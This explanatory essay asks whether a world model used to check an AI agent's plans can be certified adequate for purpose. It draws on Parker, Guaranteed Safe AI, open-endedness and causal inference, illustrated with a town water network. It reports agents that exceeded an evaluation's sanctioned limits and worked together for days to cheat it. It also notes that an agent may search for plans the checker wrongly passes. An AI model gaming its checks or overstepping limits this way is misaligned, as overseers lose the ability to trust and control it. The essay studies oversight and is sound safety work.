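# Can a world model be certified as adequate for checking an open-ended AI agent?

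## What is adequacy for purpose, and how would a world model check an AI agent?

Adequacy for purpose is a standard for judging scientific and engineering models. A model meets it when people who use the model in a stated way, in stated circumstances, very probably achieve a stated goal. For example, a subway map that distorts distances is adequate for planning a train journey but not for judging how far it is to walk.

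Adequacy for purpose matters to AI safety because some proposals for controlling AI agents, programs that choose their own actions in pursuit of a task, rely on a world model. A world model is a mathematical description of what would happen if the agent took a given action in a given state of the world. A computer would check the agent's plan against the model and block the plan if it leads to an unacceptable outcome there. People who rely on this check need some reason to trust the model. Adequacy for purpose offers a modest one, which is that the model is good enough for checking this agent even if it is wrong about a great deal. This is harder to establish for an open-ended agent, whose overseers cannot list its future actions and plans in advance. Whether a certificate tied to a purpose can hold for such an agent depends on what adequacy for purpose requires in detail.

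### Verification, confirmation and their limits

By the early 1990s, American regulators relied on computer models to judge, for example, whether a proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, would be safe, and modellers had begun calling their models "verified" or "validated". Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) objected to both words in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*. Verifying a statement means showing that it is true, which they argued is possible only in a closed system, such as a proof in logic, where nothing outside the premises can affect the result. In their example, a researcher says that if it rains tomorrow, she will stay home and revise a paper. It rains, but she is out because her mother has died. Her statement was incomplete rather than false, because it left out a circumstance she had not thought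 to list.

Models of natural systems are incomplete in the same way. A groundwater model needs a value for the conductivity of the rock in every cell of its grid, but hydrologists measure conductivity in only a few places and usually on a much smaller scale than the cells. The measurements rest on further assumptions. When a prediction fails, the modeller often cannot tell which assumption is at fault. A successful prediction leaves the modeller in a worse position, because several different models can produce the same output, and two errors inside one model can cancel each other, so that, as Oreskes and colleagues put it, "a faulty model may appear to be correct".

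A good match with data confirms a model by degrees. More observations, and more varied ones, make it more probable that the model's underlying picture of the system is sound. They never prove it, because it is a fallacy (affirming the consequent) to conclude that a model is right because its predictions came true. Hydrologists had already carried out post-audits, in which they compared the forecasts of "validated" models with events years later. In a review of five post-audits, none of the models had predicted the future accurately. Typically the modellers had either misconceived the system or failed to foresee a change in it, and in several cases they had fitted the model to a short record that did not span the natural range of conditions. Oreskes and colleagues thought their conclusion also applied to many biological, economic and artificial intelligence models.

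Oreskes and colleagues had already discussed in their notes the idea that a model need only be adequate for a given purpose, and they were wary of it. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories had proposed it for Yucca Mountain, where the purpose was compliance with federal regulations. Oreskes and colleagues replied that this leaves open whether the regulations are adequate. The Sandia engineers also held that testing a model in conditions irrelevant to compliance wastes resources and can lead people to reject useful models. Oreskes and colleagues granted that this may sometimes be so, but answered that success in varied conditions lends a model important support and that failure there shows its limits. Both replies also apply to a model that checks an AI agent, because people have to judge whether the safety rules themselves are adequate and decide how far from ordinary operation the tests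 should go.

### Parker's definitions

The philosopher Wendy Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, accepts the warning about verification but also doubts that it makes sense to confirm a model at all. Most models contain simplifications that their builders know to be false, so there is little point in gathering evidence that the whole model is true. Trying to confirm models also does harm, because when a model fits some data, its users come to trust other outputs that the simplifications may have made inaccurate. Parker argues that evaluators should instead test a hypothesis of the form "model M is adequate for purpose P", where P is a goal such as predicting, explaining or teaching something.

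She gives that hypothesis two readings. A model is adequate *in an instance* if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose. Suppose a climate scientist uses a model to find out whether greenhouse gases caused most of the warming since 1950, and gets the right answer. The model was adequate in that instance, even if the same method would often give wrong answers about other changes in the climate.

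The stronger reading concerns a *type* of use, which Parker also calls a context of use. Three things make up a context: the type of user, the method, and the range of circumstances. If C stands for the context, model M is adequate for P in C when

Pr(the user achieves P | the user applies M in an instance of type C) ≥ 1 − δ

for some small δ. The inequality is a compact way of writing her phrase "very likely". Parker leaves the threshold open, since it should depend on how much is at stake, and takes no side on whether the probability is a long-run frequency or a propensity. The claim concerns what would happen if uses of type C occurred, so it can be true of a model that nobody has used yet.

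Her main example is a computer model of storm surge, the local rise in sea level when a hurricane is near. The purpose is to predict whether the surge at particular places on the United States coast will exceed preset hazardous levels during a 48-hour forecast period. The users are forecasters at the National Hurricane Center, who follow a particular procedure. The circumstances are the usual ones, with no power cuts to the computers and a climate like today's. If the model is adequate in this context, forecasters who follow that procedure in those circumstances will very probably be right about whether the surge will exceed those levels. This doesn't show that the model would be adequate with a different procedure, in a warmer climate, or for predicting the exact height of the water.

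Certifying a model for checking an AI agent requires defining adequacy for a type of use, because we can usually judge adequacy in a single instance only after we know the outcome.

Once the purpose is fixed, a model is either adequate for it or not. But many purposes can be achieved to different degrees, and for these Parker defines a graded notion of fitness. She ranks the possible achievements from the least acceptable, P_min, to the most that anyone wants, P_max, and a model is fitter the higher the rank for which it is adequate. For example, a teaching model that almost always raises students' knowledge of geography a little is fit for its purpose, but it would be fitter if it almost always raised that knowledge a lot.

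On Parker's account, then, an adequate model must jointly suit its target (the thing it represents), the user, the method, the circumstances and the goal. Philosophers have mostly asked how a model relates to its target, but a misfit with any of the five can make it inadequate. A delicate physical model fails in a building that vibrates. Very accurate equations explain nothing to users who cannot see the explanation in them. A forecasting model fails if one of its simplifications amplifies the errors its users typically make when they estimate the starting conditions, though it might succeed if they used another method to estimate them.

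In one of her real cases, Haasnoot and co-workers built a model to screen and rank water policies for the Rhine delta in the Netherlands up to the end of this century. The model had to be accurate enough about floods, droughts and their effects, but it also had to run fast, because the planners wanted to compare many courses of action within a five-year programme. A more faithful model that took a month for each run would have been worse for them.

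These demands may make adequacy too hard to establish, as Joel Katzav has argued for climate models. He recommends asking only whether the models' results are "real possibilities", roughly, outcomes that nobody has good reason to rule out. Parker answers that identifying real possibilities is itself a purpose, and an easier one. When evaluators cannot show that a model predicts well, they can ask whether it is adequate for something more modest that they also care about. Sometimes they cannot show that it is adequate for any useful purpose, which is itself worth knowing. Parker's reply is a convincing defence of the concept, but it does not give anyone a model that predicts well.

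### Testing for adequacy

Evidence about a model's adequacy can come from how it was built. For example, we can tell without running it that a climate model whose ocean is a motionless slab cannot show how ocean currents will change. Evidence can also come from testing the model's components. Engineers sometimes set a limit in advance, such as requiring one component's output to be within five per cent of measurements.

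Direct testing means trying the model in a sample of the uses for which it is claimed to be adequate. For example, to test whether a model predicts the output of a group of wind turbines to a given accuracy, an evaluator checks its predictions on several occasions of the right type. How strongly the results support the claim depends on the size of the sample and on whether the occasions were random, unusually easy or unusually hard.

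Often a direct test is impossible or should not be run. Parker mentions a model of how radioactive material would spread after a breach at a nuclear reactor, which could be tested directly only if a breach occurred. Models that compare several possible futures are also hard to test directly, since at most one of the futures will happen. Evaluators then test the model indirectly, by looking at its performance in other uses and arguing from there. For the reactor, they might check how well the model reproduces the spread of other substances in other places. If those places are flat and the reactor sits among hills, good results are weak evidence. For the Rhine model, Haasnoot and co-workers checked whether it correctly placed the water level in a key group of lakes above or below the damage thresholds in past years. They also changed the dikes in the model and asked experts and stakeholders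 whether the resulting fall in flood damage looked plausible. The strength of an indirect test depends on how well evaluators can argue that the tested use resembles the intended one in the respects that matter, and Parker concedes that such arguments can be hard to make.

Adequacy is harder to judge when a model's errors cancel. Parker does not treat cancellation as a defect in itself. A model can be adequate because all its errors are small or because its large errors reliably offset one another, and for a fixed context of use the two may serve equally well. Evaluators therefore cannot always judge the parts separately, because a large error in one component is no evidence against the model if another component makes up for it. But the errors cancel only under the mix of conditions in which they happen to be of equal size, and a small change in method or circumstances can leave one of them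 without an offset. Unlike an accurate model, a merely adequate one can't be expected to fit good observations wherever it is tested.

### A town's water network

To see how a world model would check an AI agent, suppose the agent operates a town's water network by opening and closing valves and setting pump speeds. It has to keep the taps running without bursting a pipe or letting the water become unsafe. Too much pressure can burst a pipe, while too little can let dirty groundwater seep in through leaks. Water can also become unsafe if it stands in the tank until its chlorine is gone.

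The *state* of the network is everything the model tracks at one moment, which here means the pressure at each junction, the level in the tank and the chlorine at various points. An *action* is what the agent does next, such as choosing one setting of all the valves and pumps for five minutes. The same action in the same state can have different results because the town's water use varies. The *transition probability* p(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the network will be in state s′ five minutes after the agent takes action a in state s. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state, for instance "run the second pump whenever the tank is below two metres". A plan may be a policy or a list of actions for the coming day.

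The real network has its own transition probabilities, which nobody knows exactly. A world model supplies estimates of them, p̂(s′ | s, a). Given a starting state s₀ and a series of actions, the probability that the model assigns to a particular course of events is the product

p̂(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · p̂(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · p̂(s₃ | s₂, a₂) · …

The model's estimate of the plan's risk is the sum of this product over every course of events in which a pipe bursts or the water becomes unsafe.

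### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give the fullest account of how to build a check on this basis in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that no amount of testing can give the kind of assurance for an AI system that society demands for aircraft or nuclear plants, because testers may miss a serious failure and conditions change after release. Their alternative has three components. The world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings. The specification states formally which outcomes are acceptable. For the water network, it might require that over the next 24 hours pressure at every junction stays between 20 and 70 metres (measured as the height of a column of water) and chlorine stays within set limits, with a probability of failure below one in ten thousand. The verifier is the procedure that proves, or puts a bound on, how far a plan meets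 the specification according to the world model. Together, these components form a checker that passes or rejects what the agent proposes.

Their Definition 3.1 calls a system guaranteed safe if it carries a quantitative safety guarantee that these components produce, under three conditions:

1. The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation.
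2. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the AI system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof, a bound on a probability, or an estimate that converges as computation grows.
3. The world model covers all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the specification, and where feasible it overstates the range of what could happen.

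The framework sets no conditions on how the agent works. A neural network that nobody understands can propose the plan, and the guarantee still holds if the verifier can show that the plan meets the specification. Verifiers fall into eleven levels, from no quantitative guarantee to a proof short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues count only the top three as strong.

Even at the top level, the guarantee holds only "with respect to the world model". If the model of the pipes is poor, a perfect proof can still lead to a false pass, in which the checker approves a plan that would violate the specification in reality. Dalrymple and colleagues, who reject the objection that the world is too complex to model well enough, give a simple rule for carrying a guarantee from model to world. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a policy provably meets the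 specification in the model for n steps, then it meets the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A day has 288 five-minute steps, so with ε at one in a thousand the rule gives 0.999²⁸⁸, or about 75 per cent. To keep that probability above 99.99 per cent, the model could be wrong at no more than about one step in 2.9 million, or about once in 27 years of continuous operation. The rule is cautious because it treats every model error as a possible disaster, and most would be harmless. Still, no town could establish such a low error rate by direct testing, and ε has to hold for the steps that the agent actually takes.

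Partly for this reason, the proposal includes safeguards after approval. Operators would watch for signs that the world model is inaccurate. If they found any, they would hand control to a trustworthy backup system, because a water network can't just be switched off. They could also approve plans for only a limited time, which makes n smaller.

Dalrymple and colleagues sort world models into six levels by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The table's right-hand column applies these levels to the water network.

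| Level | World model | For the water network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the implementation | An agent that learned from old pump records, with no separate model |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that turns current readings and valve settings into the next readings |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough credence to known human-made models | A system that proposes many candidate models of the network and ranks textbook hydraulics among the likely ones |
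| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | A model of flow and chlorine decay that engineers have gone through line by line |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws | A pipe model with a proof that it leaves out nothing that real water and steel could do |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | A proof that the control program never sends a pump command above a set speed, whatever happens in the pipes |

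In this scheme, a probabilistic causal model describes what influences what and with what probability. One system can combine rigorous models of sensors with looser models of human behaviour. Engineers have written adequate models by hand where they know or control the surroundings, as with aircraft controllers. For agents that deal directly with people, economies or ecosystems, Dalrymple and colleagues expect that machine learning may have to produce the model. The water network falls between these cases because it combines the well-understood physics of pipes with the less well-understood behaviour of customers.

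The largest programme to grow out of these ideas has changed course. ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, began Safeguarded AI in 2024 to build consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verifiable "gatekeeper". Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, says the programme changed because AI advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the £59 million programme now builds tools that AI agents can use to produce formally verified software, hardware and models; it has put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects and dropped a planned funding call for cyber-physical applications. Ammann still lists water and wastewater operations as a possible application. The programme ends in late 2027.

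### The purpose of the checker's model

Dalrymple and colleagues write that how much detail is adequate in a world model depends on the specification and on the AI system's context of use. The model may ignore most properties of the world and may be imprecise about those it does describe. A coarser description of the state can make verification easier, though it usually reduces accuracy somewhat. Like Parker, they judge a model's adequacy relative to its purpose. The model of the water network can leave out the price of electricity and the taste of the water, because neither is in the specification.

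Her five terms all apply to this case. The target is the network. The users are the verifier and the engineers who act on its verdicts. The method is the search for a proof that a plan stays within the limits. The circumstances include the town's habits, the weather and the age of the pipes. The goal is that no approved plan bursts a pipe or contaminates the water. The specification determines which outcomes the model has to get right, and the context of use determines which actions it has to be right about.

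A small calculation shows why this matters. The pressure lost along a pipe is roughly k·q², where q is the flow and k represents the pipe's roughness. Suppose the pumping station holds the pressure at 50 metres, and the main into town has k = 1 and carries 3 units of flow on an ordinary day. The loss is 9 metres, so the town gets 41. The engineers' model assumes a smoother pipe, with k = 0.5625, and overstates demand by one unit, so that q = 4. Its predicted loss is 0.5625 × 16, which is also 9 metres, so on an ordinary day the predicted pressure matches the measured pressure exactly.

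Now the agent proposes to fill the tank at midday, which sends 3 more units down the same main. The real flow is 6 and the real loss is 36 metres, so the town's pressure falls to 14, below the limit of 20. The model predicts a flow of 7 and a loss of about 27.6 metres, which would leave the pressure at 22.4, above the limit. The checker therefore passes the plan, even though the verifier makes no mistake. The plan lies outside the model's validation domain, the range of conditions and actions in which anyone has compared it with reality. The model was adequate for ordinary days, and a certificate that named only those days would still be correct.

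## Why does an open-ended agent leave the model's purpose unsettled?

The engineers choose the type of use a certificate covers when they issue it. If they cover only ordinary days and the agent later decides to fill the tank at midday, the certificate is still true but doesn't apply to that plan.

Parker's storm-surge model does not have this problem because forecasters do not choose the hurricanes. While the climate stays much the same, past storms are a reasonable sample of the ones forecasters will face, so an evaluator can test the model on them and draw a conclusion about the next storm. When a world model is used to check an agent's plans, the agent determines which cases the model is used on, because it writes the plans.

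The difference shows up in the probability at the centre of Parker's definition. Let x stand for a plan together with the state in which the agent proposes it. Let r(x) be the probability that the checker's verdict on x is right, and D(x) the share of all uses in which x comes up. The probability of a right verdict is then

Σ D(x) · r(x), summed over every x.

The checker's quality determines r(x), and the agent determines D(x). Engineers who test the model estimate this sum for the mix of plans in their tests, and the estimate applies later only if the agent proposes a similar mix. Suppose they have shown that the verdict is right at least 99.9 per cent of the time on familiar plans. If 5 per cent of the agent's later plans are of a new kind, and the others keep the old mix, the tests support a lower bound on overall accuracy of only 0.95 × 0.999, or about 94.9 per cent, because they didn't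 cover the new kind. The checker's actual accuracy may be much higher.

If the engineers define the type of use narrowly, as the plans they have tested, the certificate no longer applies whenever the agent does something else. They could instead define it as "whatever this agent proposes", so that the certificate always applies, but then nobody can draw a fair sample of the uses it covers, because the agent hasn't come up with most of them yet. Indirect testing doesn't solve this problem, because an evaluator has to know something about the intended use to argue that a tested use resembles it.

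### Two agents, one model

Suppose the town is considering two agents for its water network and plans to check both with the same model. The *scheduler* picks one of five known pump schedules each morning. The *manager* can do this too, and can also buy parts, write control code and negotiate with suppliers.

For the scheduler, the engineers can list the model's uses and sample them. Suppose that for five years the operators chose each day's schedule by lot, so that each schedule ran on about 365 days, and that the checker's verdict matched the pressure and chlorine readings every time. If those days are independent samples of the conditions the town will continue to face, the engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the verdict on any one schedule is wrong on fewer than one day in a hundred. That bound is far too weak for a specification that allows one failure in ten thousand, but more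 days would improve it, and the engineers know which days to collect.

Now the manager buys a batch of valves that close in two seconds, where the old ones took a minute. Stopping water that quickly sends a pressure wave down a long main. In a steel pipe the wave travels at roughly 1,000 metres per second. If the water was moving at one metre per second, the pressure rises above its previous level by about 1,000 × 1 ÷ 9.8, or 102 metres, and that rise alone exceeds the limit of 70 metres. The surge is over in seconds, so a model that advances in five-minute steps leaves it out.

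The manager's other powers cause different problems. It writes code that adjusts the pumps every second, so what the model treats as one action becomes three hundred. It gets cheaper electricity through a contract that lets the supplier cut power to the pumps at short notice, although the engineers had assumed a steady supply. In Parker's terms, the valves change the target, the code changes the method (since someone must now translate plans into the model's actions differently), and the contract changes the circumstances. The engineers had treated all three as fixed when they certified the model.

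The engineers could write down five hundred plans the manager might propose and test the model on those. This would be worth doing, but it would only sample the engineers' ideas, and the engineers can't know how closely the manager's plans will match them. There may still be a fact about whether the model is adequate for checking the manager, but the engineers have no sample of the manager's own plans from which to learn it.

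In *Model Evaluation*, Parker thinks a model is unlikely to be reliable across a wide range of uses by luck. She finds it more plausible that the model has properties that systematically make it succeed in that context. A model with a long and varied record of success may therefore also be reliable for plans slightly beyond that record. How far beyond depends on which properties produced the record. If the water model did well because it represents pipe friction accurately, that accuracy helps it predict the effects of a new schedule but hardly helps it predict what happens when a valve slams shut.

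Agents already do things outside their planned uses. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, into OpenAI agents that in July 2026 went beyond what an evaluation sanctioned and worked together for days on ways to cheat it. The designers presumably had not foreseen this, since they would probably have blocked it if they had.

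### A definition of open-endedness

The engineers might instead let the manager work under close human supervision for a year, log its plans and test the model on them. How much this helps depends on whether later plans resemble earlier ones. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind define open-endedness in a way that makes this question precise. They mainly argue that any AI that outdoes humans across a wide range of tasks will have to be open-ended.

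Their definition is relative to an observer, who watches a system produce a series of "artifacts" (designs, say, or moves, or plans). After seeing the first t artifacts, the observer predicts a later one, number T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how bad that prediction turns out to be, and E stands for its average over chance. The system is *novel* if

for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

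In words, if the observer stops learning at any point, then however surprising a later artifact is, a more surprising one will follow at some stage. The system is *learnable* if

for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

An open-ended system is both novel and learnable. Learnable means that seeing more of the history always makes a given future artifact easier to predict. A television that shows random noise is not novel in this sense, because the observer soon learns the statistics of the noise and nothing after that is harder to predict. A television that someone keeps switching to unrelated channels stays novel but isn't learnable, because the old channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

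The scheduler resembles the noisy television, since it can no longer surprise engineers who know how often it picks each schedule. For the manager, the engineers are the observers and its plans are the artifacts. If the loss runs from 0 (they predicted the plan exactly) to 1 (they had no idea), one simple formula that satisfies both conditions is E[ℓ(t, T)] = 1 − t/T. Engineers who build their test set after 100 plans (t = 100) then have an expected loss of 0.5 on plan 200 (T = 200), 0.9 on plan 1,000 and 0.99 on plan 10,000. If they study the first 500 plans and build a new test set, their expected loss drops to 0.5 on plan 1,000 but is still 0.95 on plan 10,000.

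A fixed test set therefore goes out of date. Learnability makes the certificate worth renewing, but the renewed one will also go out of date, because the novelty condition holds for every t. Renewal works only while the engineers can follow what the agent is doing. Hughes and colleagues give the example of an average Go player watching AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game. At some point in training, AlphaZero's play becomes so unusual that the player can no longer learn from it.

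The definition is only a limited argument against certificates. The engineers' model may accurately predict the result of a plan that surprises them, such as one in which the manager combines familiar valve settings in an order nobody expected. Novelty also doesn't require surprise to grow without limit. In the formula above, surprise never exceeds 1, and in another case it might level off at a value where the old tests are still informative.

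An agent can also stop being open-ended. Hughes and colleagues discuss AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants. Its new abilities began to level off after about a month of training, because the tasks were not rich enough and the network was too small. They call such a system finitely open-ended. A manager confined to pumps and valves might level off in the same way, and a one-year certificate needs to cover only what the manager could come up with in that year. Levelling off is much less likely if the manager is allowed to write code and strike deals.

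Even a long and varied log of plans may have large gaps. Hughes and colleagues point out that novelty and learnability "give no guarantee of coverage". Their example is again Go, where other researchers found strategies that years of inventive play had not covered. These strategies beat reimplementations of AlphaZero and were simple enough for amateurs to learn. A manager could likewise propose thousands of ingenious plans before trying something simple that the model gets wrong.

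In 2024, Hughes and colleagues did not consider then-current large AI models open-ended, because developers typically trained them on fixed data that an observer could in principle learn. They said that retraining, or some outside check on a model's ideas, could change this. An agent that tries things in a real water network and learns from the results is closer to their idea of an open-ended system, which they describe as "increasingly unpredictable by design".

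### When makers and users are different people

A similar difficulty arises with data. In *Data Models, Representation, and Adequacy-for-Purpose*, Bokulich and Parker (2021) argue for judging data, like models, by whether they are adequate for a purpose. They apply this to "data models" too, meaning processed data such as a rainfall record corrected for wind. A rain gauge reading of 35 millimetres may be too low, because wind carries some rain past the gauge, but still good enough to show that more than 10 millimetres fell. A meteorologist who has an accurate figure for the rainfall can even use the same reading to estimate the wind.

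People often use data for purposes that the collectors never had in mind, as the second use of the gauge suggests. Bokulich and Parker give the example of the Mars rover Curiosity, which carried accelerometers and gyroscopes so that it could steer and stay upright. Kevin Lewis and co-workers corrected the navigation records for disturbances that mattered to their new question, then used them to measure how gravity changed as the rover climbed Mount Sharp. They concluded that the rock underneath was too light ever to have been buried under five kilometres of sediment.

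Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues that a separation between those who generate data and those who use them can keep adequacy for purpose from being a good evaluation tool. Her example comes from microbiome bioinformatics, the computer analysis of communities of microbes. Such a separation could do damage because the people who made a dataset know its weaknesses but not what others will ask of it, and its users may not know those weaknesses. In a bad case, nobody knows enough about both the data and the question to judge whether the data are adequate.

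Bokulich and Parker recommend that a dataset carry a record of why people collected it and what they have done to it since, so that later users can judge whether it suits a new purpose. The builders of a world model could likewise list the valves, time steps and weather for which they tested it. But a record helps only if someone reads it with the new question in mind. Lewis's team knew what to correct before using navigation data to measure gravity. When the manager's electricity contract means that a model of pipes must also cover power cuts, there may be nobody checking whether the model suits that new use.

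Wallis writes about data, so applying her challenge to a world model used by an agent is an inference, and the challenge carries over only in part. The separation is there, since the builders know the model's weaknesses, the town relies on its verdicts, and the agent decides what to ask it. In one way the problem is worse than with data, because a scientist who borrows a dataset usually wants the right answer, while an agent may only be trying to get its plan passed and may search for plans that will pass.

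The checker's position is better than a dataset's in two other ways. First, the builders of a dataset may never learn of its later uses, but the checker receives every plan before the agent acts on it. An engineer could therefore stop and ask whether the model is adequate for that particular plan, and the question may well have an answer. But an engineer who must ask it of every plan is doing much of the work that the checker was supposed to take over. Second, the checker has only one job, whereas data can serve almost any purpose.

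### Stating the purpose at a higher level

That last point suggests a reply to the whole problem. However surprising the manager's plans may be, the model's purpose is always to check whether a proposed plan causes harm. On this view, the purpose seems to change only because the engineers described it too narrowly, as if each new plan brought a new purpose.

The reply is right about the goal. Parker says that evaluators must work out what would count as success before they can judge a model. The scheduler's specification does this by setting limits on pressure and chlorine. For the manager, evaluators still have to work out what counts as "harm". The model could ignore the price of electricity while the agent only ran pumps, but an agent that signs electricity contracts could bankrupt the utility without damaging any pipes. Bokulich and Parker say that they typically have specific aims in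 mind, such as finding out how much rain fell in one place last week, and they contrast these with generic aims like "making good decisions". "Tell whether any proposed plan causes harm" falls between the two, because success is well defined for each plan once people have agreed what harm is, but the range of plans has no limit.

So the reply settles the goal but leaves the type of use as open as before. In the sum Σ D(x) · r(x), a clear definition of harm defines what r(x) means for any plan, but it doesn't determine D(x), which the agent still controls. The engineers can guarantee a sum of at least 1 − δ without knowing D(x) only if r(x) is at least 1 − δ for every x. Otherwise, the agent could propose nothing but the plan on which the checker does worst. A good average over known uses was enough for the scheduler, but the higher-level purpose requires a good result in the worst case, over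 plans that nobody has listed. This leaves the mathematical question of whether only a fully correct model could meet that requirement, and the further question of whether any argument of principle rules out every fixed purpose.

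## Can a model validated on observations say what a new action will do?

A checker for an open-ended agent must be right about plans that contain novel actions, meaning actions that appear nowhere in the data used to build or test the world model. Most of that data usually comes from watching the system while its operators run it. How much a good fit to these observations proves depends on how observing an action differs from imposing one.

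### Seeing and doing

Suppose the town's water network has a relief valve, which lets water out of the main to lower the pressure. Pressure is high 20 per cent of the time. The operators open the valve in 90 per cent of high-pressure periods and in 5 per cent of low-pressure ones. The risk of a burst pipe in each kind of period is as follows:

| | Valve open | Valve closed |
|---|---|---|
| High pressure | 10% | 30% |
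| Low pressure | 0.5% | 1% |

Opening the valve reduces the risk of a burst at either pressure. Yet in the records, bursts occurred in 8.3 per cent of the periods when the valve was open and in only 1.7 per cent of those when it was closed, because the operators mostly open the valve when the pressure is already dangerous. Pressure was high in about 82 per cent of the open periods and in under 3 per cent of the closed ones.

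The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that keeps the two questions apart. P(burst | open) is the probability of a burst in periods when the valve happens to be open. P(burst | do(open)) is the probability of a burst if someone imposes "open" whatever the pressure. Imposing a valve position doesn't change how often the pressure is high to begin with, so

P(burst | do(open)) = 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.005 = 2.4%

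P(burst | do(closed)) = 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 6.8%

A model that predicts bursts from the valve's position alone can fit the records perfectly, and it will pass tests on new records as long as the operators keep their habits. But an engineer who treated its predictions as the effects of moving the valve would keep the valve closed, which nearly triples the risk. A checker has to answer interventional questions, which are about what would happen if an action were imposed, because the agent will impose its actions.

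*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines "do" using a structural causal model, which consists of an equation for the mechanism that sets each variable and probabilities for factors outside the model. In the valve example, one equation sets the pressure, another sets the valve according to the pressure and the operators' habits, and a third determines whether a pipe bursts. To compute do(open), we delete the valve's equation, fix the valve at "open" and leave the other equations unchanged.

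In their example, records show that 74 per cent of patients who took a drug survived, against 32 per cent of those who did not. But if a health official gave the drug to everyone, 25 per cent would survive, compared with 40 per cent if nobody got it. Doctors had prescribed it for a symptom that occurred only in patients with a natural resistance to the disease. The drug helped those patients, who usually survived anyway, and was fatal to everyone else.

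### Adjustment and overlap

The calculation that gave 2.4 and 6.8 per cent is called adjustment. If z stands for the condition that influenced the choice of action (here the pressure), the general formula is

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) · P(z), summed over every z.

Everything on the right can come from records, so the operators' logs are enough to correct the mistake if two requirements hold.

One is that somebody measured the common cause, though sometimes a substitute will do. In the drug example nobody needs to measure resistance, because the doctors based their decisions on the symptom, and adjusting for the symptom gives the correct 25 and 40 per cent. For the valve, the logs must contain whatever the operators responded to. If an experienced operator opens the valve when she hears knocking in the main, and nobody records the knocking, adjusting for pressure won't fully correct the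 estimate.

Even if the logs had left out the pressure, they would still limit the possible burst rates under do(open). The operators opened the valve in 22 per cent of periods, and 1.8 per cent of all periods had both an open valve and a burst. Imposing "open" would have changed nothing in the periods when the valve was already open, so the burst rate under do(open) is at least 1.8 per cent. In the other 78 per cent of periods anything might have happened, so the rate could be as high as 79.8 per cent. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (2023) extends such bounds to sequences of actions and uses them to test "digital twins", which are detailed simulations of particular real systems. A twin that predicted a 1 per cent burst rate under do(open) would fail the test, but one that predicted 40 per cent would pass, although the true rate is 2.4 per cent. Observational data can therefore prove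 a twin wrong, but they can't certify it without strong assumptions, such as that every common cause of the action and the outcome was recorded.

The other requirement is overlap, or positivity, which means that the operators sometimes took each action in each condition. If they had always opened the valve at high pressure, the logs would have no entry for "high, closed", and the 30 per cent in the table would be missing. The burst rate under do(closed) could then be anything from 0.8 to 20.8 per cent. More logs from the same operators would not narrow that range.

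The records contain no outcomes for a new action under any condition. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) proves a general version of this point. For any sequence of actions that the operators did not follow every time, the system could have responded to that sequence differently and still left exactly the same records. The proof changes only what would have happened on the occasions when the operators did something else, which means every occasion for an action they never took.

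Nearly every long plan is new in this sense. Even with only two valve positions at each of a day's 288 steps, there are about 5 × 10⁸⁶ possible day-long plans. To predict the result of an untried plan, engineers must assume that each step works as it did in the records, whatever came before it. That assumption requires the model's description of the state to include everything relevant.

### When a model takes an action as evidence

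A world model trained on operators' logs can wrongly treat an action as evidence about hidden conditions, even if nobody queries it about the valve alone. Suppose again that the logs leave out the pressure, and that the agent, which can't see the pressure either, proposes to keep the valve closed. In the logs, a closed valve was a sign of low pressure. If the model treats the agent's proposal like an operator's choice, it puts the chance of high pressure at 2.6 per cent when the true chance is still 20 per cent. It then predicts a burst risk of 1.7 per cent instead of 6.8 per cent, so the checker may pass the plan.

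*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses this error in sequence models, such as large language models, which predict the next item in a series from the items before it. In its simplest example, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns from her choices and their results. The model then has to choose a box without information about where the prize is. Every box opened in its data held a prize, so it predicts a prize with certainty whichever box it picks. The correct probability is one half, which the model gets if it treats its own pick as an intervention, do(a), that gives no evidence about where the prize was.

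They also built a game with five slot machines, one of which paid out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The model imitated an imperfect expert who chose the best machine 60 per cent of the time. When the model treated its past choices as evidence, it settled on the best machine in one of three twenty-round runs and mostly kept to a wrong one in the other two. In three runs where it treated them as interventions, it tried more machines early on and was mostly playing the best one by the end.

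Ortega and colleagues point out that the problem would remain even if the records contained every possible sequence of actions and results, because an unrecorded factor influenced which actions the expert took. But the error is negligible when observations reveal that factor. In the valve example, giving the model readings from a pressure gauge would remove the error. Correcting it without the gauge requires knowing what causes what, because a model of the sequence alone does not determine which events an intervention would change.

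### The causal hierarchy theorem

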